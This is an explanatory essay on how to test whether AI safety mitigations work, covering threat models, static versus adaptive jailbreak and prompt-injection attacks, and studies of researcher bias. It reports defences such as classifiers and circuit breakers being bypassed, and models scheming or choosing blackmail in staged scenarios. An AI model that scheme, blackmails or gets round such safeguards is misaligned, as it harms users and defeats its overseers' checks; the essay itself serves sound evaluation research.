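# Designing fair tests of whether an AI safety mitigation works

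## What a test of a safety mitigation has to show

A safety mitigation is anything people add to an artificial intelligence (AI) system to make harmful behaviour less likely. Developers add mitigations to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models can give users dangerous information and, when they work on their own as agents, can take harmful steps that nobody requested. Mitigations take money and computing time, and some block harmless requests, so it matters whether they work. Testing this is hard because the same mitigation can look excellent or worthless depending on how testers attack it, what they count and what they compare it with, and there are several defensible options for each.

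Some safety mitigations are filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two programs that block text on forbidden subjects such as chemical weapons. One checks what the user sends to a chatbot, and the other checks what the model writes. They are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round a model's safety training.

Other mitigations change the model itself. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with the safety lab Apollo Research on training against "scheming", pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. According to the summary in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, the training cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's model o3 from 13.0% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations.

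The simplest mitigation is to add a sentence to the model's instructions. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models in staged scenarios of blackmail, espionage and murder under five sets of instructions, one of which told the model to behave safely. That instruction barely helped with DeepSeek V3.2, which still had a harmful rate of 73%. Several OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had harmful rates of 0–1% under every set of instructions, so the scenarios could not show whether the safety instruction helps those models.

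The filter is also a defence, meaning a mitigation meant to work even when someone is trying to get round it. The other two need not be defences, so a fair test of them is different.

### The parts of a test

Every test starts from a claim about what the mitigation achieves and on which system. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, asks developers to turn a usage policy ("users may not do X") into a requirement ("the safeguards must prevent users from doing X"), with the attackers and assumptions written down. The claim should name the system because results on one model often don't hold on another, so a claim like "paraphrasing the user's message works" is too loose to test. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), that defence cut successful attacks on the model Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 5%. On Mistral-7B,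 60% of attacks succeeded with the defence and 50% without it, though that comparison is provisional and rests on a simple rule-based grader.

The threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, what access they have and how much effort they can spend. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), which is mostly about image classifiers, argues that without one a defence is often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". If the developer never says which attackers count, a critic can beat any filter by assuming an attacker who can rewrite the model's internals, and the developer can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy when the attacker has full access to the system but can change no part of the input by more than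 0.031. An attack within that limit that brought accuracy below 90% would disprove it.

The attack is what the testers do to try to defeat the defence. A static attack set is a fixed list of attack prompts written before the defence existed. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence. The attack budget for either kind is the attempts, computing power, time and people the attacker may use.

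The metric is the quantity the testers report, most often the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful goals, or of attempts, that the test counts as achieved. A grader, either a person or a program, marks each response as harmful or not. The estimand is the exact quantity in the world that the metric is meant to estimate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain it with a drug trial in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the old one. The survival rates differ, but "the new treatment is better" is a claim about future patients, and it treats survival as the outcome that matters. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other, no sample size would have made the comparison valid.

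The last two parts are the baseline and the decision rule. The baseline is the system or method that testers compare the mitigated system against, often the same model with the mitigation switched off. With the decision rule, testers set in advance which results count for the claim, which count against it, and what follows. AISI puts the decision last in its five steps, after the developer has listed the safeguards, gathered evidence and planned for reassessment.

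### One filter, two honest teams

Suppose a company puts a filter in front of its chatbot, and two teams test it on the same 100 harmful requests with the same grader. Both report their methods and results truthfully. Team A takes old jailbreak prompts from published papers and tries one per request. The filter reduces the number of requests that succeed from 40 to 2. Team B studies the filter, writes attacks designed to get past it, and makes up to 50 attempts per request. It gets harmful answers to 95 of the 100 requests.

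| Part of the test | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The filter stops known attacks | A determined attacker can beat the filter |
| Threat model | A person who copies old prompts and tries once | A skilled person who studies the filter and persists |
| Attack | Static set | Adaptive |
| Budget per request | 1 attempt | 50 attempts |
| Metric | Requests answered on the only attempt | Requests answered at least once in 50 attempts |
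| Baseline | Same chatbot, no filter: 40 of 100 | None |
| Decision rule | None stated | None stated |
| Result with filter | 2 of 100 | 95 of 100 |

Much of the gap between the two teams could come from the number of attempts rather than from skill. Suppose Team A had kept its old prompts and the filter had stayed the same, but the team had made 50 attempts on each request, each with the same independent 2% chance of success. It would then have got through on about 64 requests instead of 2. By the same arithmetic, Team B needed a success rate of only about 6% per attempt to get through on 95. These figures are rough, because real attempts are not independent and some requests are harder than others, but the effect is real. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to one of the safer models in an earlier comparison. They allowed 50 tries per request, at a setting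 that makes the model's answers more random, and counted 83% of the requests as successes. The earlier comparison had reported 31% for single tries, with a different grader.

Skill matters too, and a gap like the one between the two teams is plausible. Researchers who re-tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks found gaps about as wide for most of them.

Neither team can say whether the filter is worth having. Team A can't because nobody knows how many of the company's real attackers stop after one borrowed prompt, and Team B can't because it has no baseline. Suppose Team B's tailored attacks would work half the time on the unfiltered chatbot. An attacker would then need two attempts on average without the filter, and about 17 with it, because the success rate drops to 6%. Eight times the work might deter most casual offenders, and 17 suspicious messages would give the company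 17 chances to notice the account. But the filter might achieve little if a program sends all 17 in a minute and nobody is watching. Neither team measured what the filter costs to run or how many harmless requests it blocks, so a filter that blocked every message would have passed both tests perfectly.

Anthropic tested its own filter, a set of classifiers, against both machine-generated prompts and human attackers. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. Anthropic also reported that the classifiers required 23.7% more computing and that refusals rose by 0.38%, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It then opened a guarded model to the public for a week, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak it. Four of them got detailed answers to all eight forbidden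 questions, and Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across all the questions.

The 4.4% and the universal jailbreak do not contradict each other. The contest does not show what would happen in ordinary use, because two of its conditions helped the attackers. Contestants could see from an automatic grader when they were getting close, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week when it would normally have patched them. For a later version of the filter, Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing, a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries, and one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. That is a strong record, but the test had a different attack budget and counted results differently, so comparing it directly with the contest would not show how much the filter improved.

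### Why refuting is easier than confirming

If the company had advertised its filter as unbreakable, Team B's first success would have disproved the claim. "No attack gets through" is a universal statement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that no number of favourable observations can verify such a statement, while a single genuine counter-instance refutes it. Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for the same reason, since the defender has to show that no attack works and the attacker has to show only one that does.

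Most claims worth making about a mitigation are comparative rather than universal. Examples are "the filter makes successful attacks rarer" and "the filter makes successful attacks take more effort". Either can be true even if a critic finds one break, or 95. To refute them, a critic has to compare against a baseline without the filter and show that the rate of successful attacks, or the effort they take, is about the same. Many disputes over mitigations arise because people confuse comparative claims with universal ones, as when a developer shows that attacks became rarer and lets readers conclude that the system is secure, or a critic shows a break and lets them conclude that the mitigation is useless.

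An attack refutes even a universal claim only if the claim covers that attack and the observation is correct. Carlini and colleagues hold critics to the threat model that the defender stated. If the defender claims that a defence withstands changes up to a certain size on one measure, an attack that stays small on some other measure does not refute the claim, though it is useful research and may show that the defence has little practical value. Popper allowed that measurement error can also produce an apparent refutation, and graders do err. Anthropic found that 0.26% of the submissions in its contest would have come out differently if the grader had run again. For real support, Popper required researchers to lay down "criteria of refutation" before they look, and a decision rule sets those criteria.

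How much support a mitigation gains by surviving a test depends on the test. Popper held that a success counts only if the test was risky, so that the theory might well have failed it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo made this idea more exact with the concept of a severe test. Her minimum condition, in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), is that data that agree with a claim are no evidence for it if the method was practically bound to find agreement and had little capacity to find flaws. In the full version, given in Mayo (2024), there is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found it flawed if it were.

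Her example of a test without severity is a model from medicine that passed a test it could hardly have failed. Researchers at Duke University built the model to predict which chemotherapy would suit a patient, and more than 100 patients signed up for trials based on it. A student later disclosed that the developers had kept the samples that fitted the model best and removed over half of the originals. When outside statisticians kept the training data and the test data apart, the predictions were no better than chance.

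A test can be severe for one claim and not for another. Team A's test was severe for the claim that the filter stops nearly all old published prompts. If the filter let one in ten of them through, a random draw of 100 would yield 2 or fewer successes only about once in 500 tests, so Team A's result is good evidence for that claim. But Team A would have seen the same 2 successes whether or not the filter resists people who study it, because it never tried attacks by such people. Mayo distinguishes a poorly tested claim from an improbable one, and the claim about resistance is untested but might still be true.

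Nobody can calculate severity as precisely for adaptive attacks, because the chance that a given group of attackers would have found a hole depends on their talent, their time and the hole. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which argues for mathematical guarantees of safety, objects to red-teaming (hiring people to attack a system) because the attackers may miss a serious flaw. An exercise that finds nothing is indeed not proof of safety, but it can still be useful evidence. A skilled, well-paid team with full access is more likely to find a hole than an unmotivated team without it, and testers can roughly estimate the difference by giving the same teams a system with a known weakness and seeing how often they find it.

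### Average case and worst case

An average-case claim concerns a rate over a stated population, such as a filter stopping 95% of the harmful requests that users actually send. A worst-case claim concerns the most damaging thing that an attacker within the threat model can achieve. Carlini and colleagues explain that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to test an average-case claim. Random sampling reveals very little about the worst case. A system that fails once in a billion inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure in a million random trials, so only a deliberate search for failures is likely to distinguish it from a system that never fails. The worst case is at least as bad as whatever that search finds, and a better search may find something worse.

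Whether the average-case or the worst-case claim matters more depends on the harm. If the danger is rude or sloppy answers, each does a little damage and the average is the right thing to measure. If one detailed answer about a weapon could kill many people, the average is of little use. A universal jailbreak is especially bad because its finder can publish it, and then everyone's attempts succeed. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that when a system passes 999 cases in 1,000, a safety researcher learns more from the one failure than from the score. He also concedes that no finite set of tests can cover the inputs of a general-purpose system. An honest worst-case claim therefore has to specify who looked for a break without finding one, what access they had, and how many hours they spent.

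Mitigations that are not defences raise the same issue, even without a human attacker. The fall in o3's covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4% is an average over the situations that the researchers built. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk on the study, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes this as the easy, non-adversarial case because, unlike in an earlier study of deliberately planted misbehaviour, nobody had prompted or trained the model to resist the new training. The figure is good evidence that the training changes how o3 usually behaves in such situations, but weak evidence about a model that is working against the training. Averages can also hide bad cases. Some models in *From 8B to Frontier* looked safe when tested only on blackmail but were dangerous in the other scenarios.

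Researchers often don't test the worst case. Navaie coded ten alignment papers in a pilot for a larger survey and found worst-case or adversarial results in four. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. With only ten papers and a single coder, the true share reporting worst-case results could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. Even on the most generous reading of the pilot, fewer than three papers in ten have had their main claim checked by somebody else.

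## Evidence that researchers' hopes shape their study designs

The two teams that tested the filter got 2 and 95 successes because they designed different tests. The claim that each team designed the test most likely to give the answer it wanted needs separate evidence. Psychologists have shown by experiment that design choices affect results, but the evidence that researchers' hopes affect those choices is weaker. Most of it is correlational, and very little comes from AI research.

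### Different designs, opposite answers

In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) had 15 teams design studies to test five hypotheses, each already supported by one unpublished study. One hypothesis was that people trust a negotiator less after an extreme opening offer. Another was that people condemn doping in sport more when it breaks the competition's rules than when it breaks the law. The organisers gave the teams each question without the predicted answer, so that nobody would design a study to confirm it. Including the original studies, this produced 64 sets of materials, all online questionnaires. More than 15,000 people in two separate samples took part, and the version of each study they saw was chosen at random.

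For four of the five hypotheses, materials from different teams produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions. The same happened for three of the five when the organisers repeated everything with the second sample. Even the doping question, which had the narrowest spread in the repeat, had effects ranging from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary, and psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The choice between reasonable questionnaires could therefore determine whether the results supported or contradicted the hypothesis.

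Each version went to a random draw of participants, so differences between the people who answered can't explain the gaps in results. The changes in design caused them. Luck explains little of the variation, because the 64 effects in the first sample correlated at 0.92 with the 64 in the second. A design that produced a high effect size in one sample generally did so in the other. The results also looked much the same after Landy and colleagues dropped the 18 sets of materials that outside scientists had rated least informative, so the spread didn't come from a few bad studies. No team was reliably better than the others at getting large effects.

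All five original studies replicated when the organisers reran them with the original materials, but three of the five hypotheses got no convincing support across all the designs. One of these was that people openly admit to automatic prejudice. The original questionnaire asked whether people "sometimes" had prejudiced gut reactions, and Landy and colleagues concede that this wording may have nudged people towards agreeing. The wording may reflect the designer's hopes, but it is weak evidence of their influence. The organisers had asked colleagues for effects that already had some initial support, so every original study had to have worked, whatever its designer had hoped for.

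The project's organisers also showed the materials to 141 scientists and asked them to predict the results. Their average forecasts correlated at 0.71 with the actual effects. Much of that accuracy came from knowing which hypotheses were true, but the forecasters could also tell, less accurately, which designs would give larger effects for the same hypothesis. A researcher who wants a particular answer can therefore choose a design that makes it more likely, and may do so without noticing. Landy and colleagues write that psychologists who think moral judgement is intuitive tend to test it with simple, emotive stories, while those who think it rests on reasoning tend to use complicated dilemmas.

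We can't use these results to estimate the size of the effect in AI research, since a questionnaire on doping is very unlike an attack on a filter. But the general point should still apply, because testing a mitigation involves at least as many design choices. AI researchers can also compare designs more easily, because they can run every team's design on the same copy of a model without recruiting thousands of people.

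### Seventy-one teams and one dataset

*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) is the most direct attempt to link researchers' views to their results. It uses records from an earlier experiment in which 158 social scientists, in 71 teams, received the same survey data and were asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before anyone analysed the data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams first reproduced a published study that had found no effect, then extended it as they saw fit. They produced 1,253 statistical models. With the highest and lowest tenths excluded, the estimates ranged from a fall of 7 percentage points in support to a rise of 5 for each one-point increase in the immigrant share of the population.

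Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration, 31 as moderate and 9 as anti-immigration. The average estimates were +1.4 points for the pro-immigration teams, −0.8 for the moderates and −1.9 for the anti-immigration teams, which is a small gap given how widely the estimates varied. It grew to 8.5 points once Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, skills, experience and, above all, academic disciplines. The adjusted gap had a p-value of 0.008, meaning that a gap at least that large would arise less than once in a hundred times if views made no difference. (Researchers conventionally call a result significant when this figure is below 0.05.)

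They then looked for the choices behind the gap. No single choice mattered much, but combinations of five did:

- whether to merge the survey's questions about different programmes into one score
- whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as yearly arrivals
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
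- whether to include the 2016 survey.

Borjas and Breznau calculated that these five decisions account for 68% of the adjusted gap, or 54% with another measure of a team's views. Both figures are probably too high. Borjas and Breznau scored each combination of choices by averaging the estimates from all the models that used it. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations with the lowest scores, so those scores are averages of the same teams' results. If every team had chosen a unique combination, this method would have attributed the whole gap to the decisions, even if something else had caused it.

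Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the published numbers but rejected the conclusion. Their main objection is that a coding error effectively removed 80 estimates, from four teams, that contradicted the hypothesis. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that the adjustment compares teams within the same disciplinary category, and the coding left these four teams alone in theirs, with nothing to compare them to. With those estimates restored, the link was no longer significant. It also disappeared when Auspurg and Brüderl constructed the outcome and weighted the models as an earlier paper on the same data had done. Of the 84 versions of the analysis they ran, only the original and two close variants showed a significant link.

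The reply, Borjas and Breznau's *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), calls the claim of a coding error false and says no correction is needed. It adds that the original paper had acknowledged its small sample and its reliance on secondary data. Another version of the reply suggests that Auspurg and Brüderl are themselves biased, because they have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile. That is possible, but people who check studies may also pick ones that already look doubtful, and the count alone can't show which explanation is right. *The new rule in economics* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, points out that the standard for significance loosened during the exchange. The original paper starred results with p-values below 0.10, and a table in the reply starred those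 below 0.20.

Borjas and Breznau reported 883 models, of which 88% showed a link at the 0.10 level, while Auspurg and Brüderl found no link in 81 of 84. The counts differ because the two pairs disagreed about which analyses are reasonable, and neither had to commit to a list before seeing the data, as a registered report would have required. The argument for adjusting by discipline is reasonable, since a researcher's training could affect both their politics and their methods. But the finding is fragile because it disappears when 4 of 71 teams return to the analysis, whether the treatment of those four was an error or a defensible choice. There were only nine anti-immigration teams to begin with, and a team needed just one member who favoured tougher laws to be put in that group.

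So the study doesn't establish that researchers' views shaped their estimates, but its margins of error are too wide to rule that out. Even if the link had held up, it would have been a correlation, since the researchers' politics weren't randomly assigned, and Borjas and Breznau call their analysis exploratory. The spread of the 1,253 estimates still shows that choices of analysis can matter as much as choices of materials did in Landy and colleagues' study.

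The causal evidence is firmer on a related question, how researchers judge other people's designs. Borjas and Breznau describe two experiments in which reviewers received papers that were identical except for the conclusion. In one, from 1975, psychologists assessed a study of student activists who had occupied a campus building. Left-leaning reviewers rated the paper higher when it reported that the activists had greater well-being. In the other, Norwegian researchers rated the same research design as better when its results had left-liberal implications. Each reviewer saw a randomly assigned conclusion, so the conclusion caused the difference in ratings. Judging a finished design is different from choosing one, but anyone who designs a study also has to judge which designs are good. These experiments are fairly directly relevant to AI safety because the people who review papers on mitigations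 often have strong views about whether mitigations work, though the size of any effect there is unknown.

### Sponsors and loyalties in treatment research

Medicine has stronger evidence that study results tend to favor the side the researchers have a stake in. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) collected trials comparing newer schizophrenia drugs with one another. They took the abstracts of 30 trials funded by drug companies, replaced the drug names with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B", removed the doses, and asked two doctors which drug came out ahead. The doctors agreed with each other on all 30 trials, and in 27 of them they chose the sponsor's drug.

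Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid for them. Companies may pay for trials when they have good reason to think their drug is better, but that can't fully explain these results. Two drugs can't each be better than the other unless the trials measured different things, and what to measure is a design choice.

Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for features that might have helped the sponsor, many of which concerned the dose of the rival drug. For risperidone, they cite about 4 mg a day as the advisable dose. The manufacturer's own trials used ranges such as 2–6 mg, while competitors' trials often allowed 10 or even 12 mg, enough to increase side effects without making the drug work any better. For olanzapine, the dose was sometimes too low, with several trials capping it at 15 mg even though 20 mg was the most effective. A company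 can make a rival drug look harmful by setting the dose too high, or useless by setting it too low, and either dose may look defensible in a protocol. Some choices were excusable, because the earliest risperidone trials probably predated the evidence on the best dose.

The links between sponsor and winner and between dose and result are both correlations. The reviewers knew who had sponsored each trial and were looking for features that favoured the sponsor. Companies may also have left losing trials unpublished, which would produce the same pattern even if no design was slanted. Heres and colleagues say they have no proof that the features they found changed any result, and that the only way to test this is to repeat a trial without the suspect feature. They describe most of the problems as subtle and don't accuse the sponsors of setting out to mislead. They suggest, among other things,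 letting the rival manufacturer propose the dose of its own drug, which is a small form of joint design.

Much of this should apply to AI. Companies test mitigations that they have built and want to use, and a developer who compares a new filter with a badly configured older one skews the result in the same way as a drug trial that uses an unfair dose of the older drug. The figure of 27 in 30 should not be applied to AI, though, because it comes from one class of drugs, in a market where a few companies were competing for the same patients. A slanted baseline should be easier to expose in AI, since repeating a comparison of two filters can take an afternoon if the code is public, while repeating a drug trial with a fairer dose takes new patients and a lot of money.

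Researchers can have this kind of bias without a financial stake. In psychotherapy, "researcher allegiance" means a researcher's preference for one treatment over another, often because they developed it or trained in it. Studies have repeatedly linked allegiance to results, but the link could run either way, because a researcher may prefer a therapy that earlier trials showed to work. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* describes how Munder and colleagues pooled 79 direct comparisons between treatments, from 48 studies of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, and found that allegiance was more strongly associated with the outcome in studies of lower methodological quality. If allegiance only reflected which treatment was better, there would be no obvious reason for this association to be stronger in weaker studies. This suggests that weaker methods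 let researchers' preferences affect the results, though the evidence is correlational and weak studies may differ from strong ones in other ways.

*A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* lists ways that researchers' allegiance to one treatment could bias a trial. They may train some of the therapists poorly, pick therapists who share their preference, communicate their enthusiasm for the treatment, or leave disappointing results unpublished. Psychotherapy trials can't prevent this with double-blinding, the usual safeguard in drug trials, because therapists know which therapy they are giving. Researchers can do these things without bad faith. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* treats allegiance as the ordinary human tendency to believe in one's own ideas, and advises against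 reading it as a deliberate attempt to skew results.

A language model won't work harder because the researcher is enthusiastic, so enthusiasm mostly can't affect the results this way when a program runs the test. Unequal effort is a bigger concern in AI. A researcher may spend three months tuning their own mitigation and an hour setting up the one they compare it with, just as a therapy study may compare a therapist trained by the method's founder with one who got a manual and a weekend course. Critics can do this too, by working hard on the attack and leaving the defence at its default settings.

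### A sceptic and a believer run the same experiment

Researchers' hopes might also affect a result after the design is settled, through the way they run the study. Richard Wiseman, a sceptic about psychic powers, and Marilyn Schlitz, who believes the evidence for them, had each tested whether people can sense an unseen person staring at them, and only Schlitz had found an effect. *Experimenter Effects and the Remote Detection of Staring* (1997) describes their joint study, in which each tested 16 participants in the same laboratory, with the same equipment and procedure. The participant sat in a room about 20 metres from the experimenter, who watched by video during 16 of 32 half-minute periods and looked away during the rest, while a machine recorded the electrical activity of the participant's skin.

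Schlitz's participants reacted significantly more when she was staring (p = 0.04), and Wiseman's did not (p = 0.64). This doesn't show that the experimenter's beliefs changed the outcome, though people often retell it as proof that they did. The right test, which compares the two groups with each other, gave a p-value of 0.17. A gap at least that large would turn up about one time in six if it made no difference who ran the session. The experimenters also didn't assign participants at random. Usually whoever was free took the next person, and sometimes they arranged in advance who would take a friend or colleague.

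A second joint study, at Schlitz's laboratory, had the same outcome. Schlitz got a borderline result (p = 0.05) and Wiseman got nothing beyond chance, according to the Psi Encyclopedia's *Richard Wiseman*. A third study, which the two ran with other colleagues, found no staring effect. In *Of two minds* (2006), Schlitz, Wiseman and colleagues consider whether this is because no such effect exists. If so, the earlier successes were due to luck or an undetected flaw in how the sessions ran. Sharing a procedure removed most differences in design, so these experiments test the experimenter's influence better than a comparison of separate studies would. But the results are too weak and inconsistent to establish a causal effect.

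Researchers' hopes have little bearing on automated tests, in which a program sends the same text to a model no matter who starts it. They matter more when a test depends on people. Two researchers with the same written protocol could recruit the same number of human attackers but brief and encourage them very differently, and the attackers' persistence would affect how many holes they found in the mitigation.

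### How much of this is known to happen in AI

AI research has clear cases of flawed tests that produced the result one side would have liked. Two come from work on image classifiers, where attackers make small changes to a picture so that the program misidentifies it. Attackers are usually allowed to change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. *A Note on Implementation Errors* (2025) shows that a published attack on one defence changed pixels by as much as 83 steps because of a mistake in its code, which made the defence look weaker than it was.

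An error in the other direction made a defence called Sabre look better. Its paper reported that the best attacks succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the previous best defence. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) found several flaws in the evaluation. One warning sign was that Sabre's reported accuracy was higher under attack than without an attack. The developers responded by adding a new component to the defence, but the revised version contained another bug. Changing one line of code reduced its accuracy under attack to below the baseline.

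Neither case is evidence about motive. Honest people often write buggy code, and two examples can't show that bugs usually favour the person who wrote them. But hopes could plausibly produce that pattern without dishonesty. A researcher whose defence scores badly will probably search the code for a mistake, while one whose defence scores well has less reason to look. Even if bugs were equally likely to raise or lower the score, more of those that raise it would reach publication. Borjas and Breznau suggest something similar as a charitable reading of their own results: researchers have limited time and stop looking once they find an appealing answer. They also expect AI to make it much easier to search through research designs for one that gives the desired result. That should particularly worry people who test mitigations, because they can already try hundreds of combinations of prompt,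 grader and threshold in a day.

A direct test would need only one change to the method of Landy and colleagues. The organisers would give every team the same mitigation, then randomly offer half of them a bonus if it holds and the other half a bonus if it fails. They would run all the designs on the same model and compare the results. Because chance would decide which result each team wanted, a consistent gap between the two groups would be causal evidence that researchers' hopes shape their designs, which the immigration study could not provide. The test might still understate the problem, since a bonus is a weaker motive than years spent on a defence or a public reputation for breaking defences.

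## Choosing the attack

A defence's measured failure rate can depend heavily on the choice of attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested two simple defences that add instructions to a model's prompt. Attacks from an existing test set succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while attacks tuned against the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. A developer who hopes a defence works therefore has a reason to prefer old attacks, and may choose ones that are too weak to test it. A critic has a reason to prefer new attacks, and may choose ones that the developer never claimed to stop.

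### Attacks that are too weak

A static attack set is a common but weak choice. Its prompts worked on some model when published, but developers may since have trained their models, or the defence itself, on them. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most security evaluations of agents still use a fixed attack strategy.

A static set can also leave out a whole type of attack. Researchers had mostly tested defences against single-message attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) tested four defences against expert humans who spread their attempts over several messages, as any chatbot user can. The humans succeeded markedly more often than six automated attacks did against the same defences.

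Static attacks are still useful as an easy test. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) deliberately tests defences with prompts that already circulate in public, and assumes the attacker doesn't know which defence is running. If a defence fails under these conditions, its developer can't attribute the failure to an unusually clever attacker.

A generic attack program is also a weak choice, because it searches automatically for a prompt that makes the model comply but takes no account of any defence around the model. The defence in *JBShield* (2025), for example, flags a prompt only when it detects two patterns in the model's internal activity, one linked to harmful subjects and the other to jailbreaks. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) built an attack on this defence in stages. The first version weakened the model's tendency to refuse but ignored the detector, and succeeded 1–6%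 of the time. A version that targeted only the detector reached 50% at best, and one that targeted both refusal and the detector reached 53.4%. If Derya and Sunar had stopped after the first version, they could have reported that JBShield blocked at least 94% of their attacks.

A defence can also look strong because the attack had too little computing power. Automated searches for attacks on language models are slow. Nasr and colleagues cite a widely used method that sends the model 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce one short piece of attack text. A team with little computing power has to cut such a search short, and a low success rate may then reflect the shortened search more than the quality of the defence.

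### What adaptive attacks have found

Researchers who study image classifiers ran into these problems first. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) broke defences from leading conferences with variants of simple, known attacks, according to Nasr and colleagues. They also credit the 2018 paper with the rule that a convincing test needs a strong adaptive attacker.

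Researchers attacking image classifiers had reliable search programs that needed little compute and could be adapted to a new defence with a little code. Nobody has an equally reliable program for language models, and people still find attacks that programs miss. Partly for this reason, many researchers went back to testing with static sets of attacks and generic programs. Nasr and colleagues judge that adaptive testing of language-model defences is now worse than it was for image classifiers a decade ago.

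Their own study covered 12 defences and four families of attack. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. One family of attack uses gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would change the model's output. Another trains a second language model to attack by trial and error, and a third repeatedly varies prompts and keeps the most promising. The fourth uses human attackers, more than 500 of whom entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the developers had originally reported success rates near zero.

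| How the defence works | Defences | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% success against the first two, 98% against RPO |
| Trains the model to resist attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Filters text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% against the first three, 71% against PIGuard |
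| Runs a check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time; 95% against MELON once the attacker knew how it worked |

Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the grader. For each defence, they picked the type of attack they thought most likely to succeed rather than running every type, which makes sense when the question is whether any attack works. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. Only one contestant had to succeed for a test to count, so the 100% doesn't show how often a typical attacker would get through.

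Nasr and colleagues warn that the numbers in the table are not necessarily comparable across defences, because the tests largely followed each defence's original set-up. PIGuard's 71% and StruQ's 100%, for example, come from different tasks and attacks, so they aren't evidence that PIGuard is the better defence.

### Attacks that are unfair to the defence

A critic can give the attacker access that the developer's claim excluded. The dispute over Circuit Breakers shows that it can be hard to tell whether this has happened. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained models so that starting a harmful answer redirects their internal activity and cuts the answer off. On Llama-3-8B, the average success rate over nine attacks and a no-attack condition fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. They limited their claim to single-turn conversations, in which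 the attacker sends one message.

One of the nine attacks uses no text and directly sets the numbers the model normally computes from its input. Zou and colleagues called this access "unrealistically strong" but reported the result as a stand-in for the worst case. The attack's success rate fell from 80.4% to 9.6%. According to Derya and Sunar, Schwinn and Geisler later made three changes to the attack and reached 100% on both released models.

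This was a fair reply, because Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness to an attacker with that access. If they had excluded such attackers, the 100% result would not have refuted their claim. The result is weak evidence about people who use a chatbot through a website, because they can send only ordinary inputs. An attacker who has the whole model could more easily retrain it until it answers, as a comment on the post *Breaking Circuit Breakers* acknowledges.

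That post appeared in July 2024, a few days after the company Gray Swan released the code for the defence. Its writers found the defence moderately vulnerable to an existing type of attack once they changed the response it aimed for, and highly vulnerable to a new attack that used the model's internal activity. A reader objected that they had tuned the first attack on one harmful request and then tested it on the same request. One of the writers replied that this attack was only the fourth variation they had tried.

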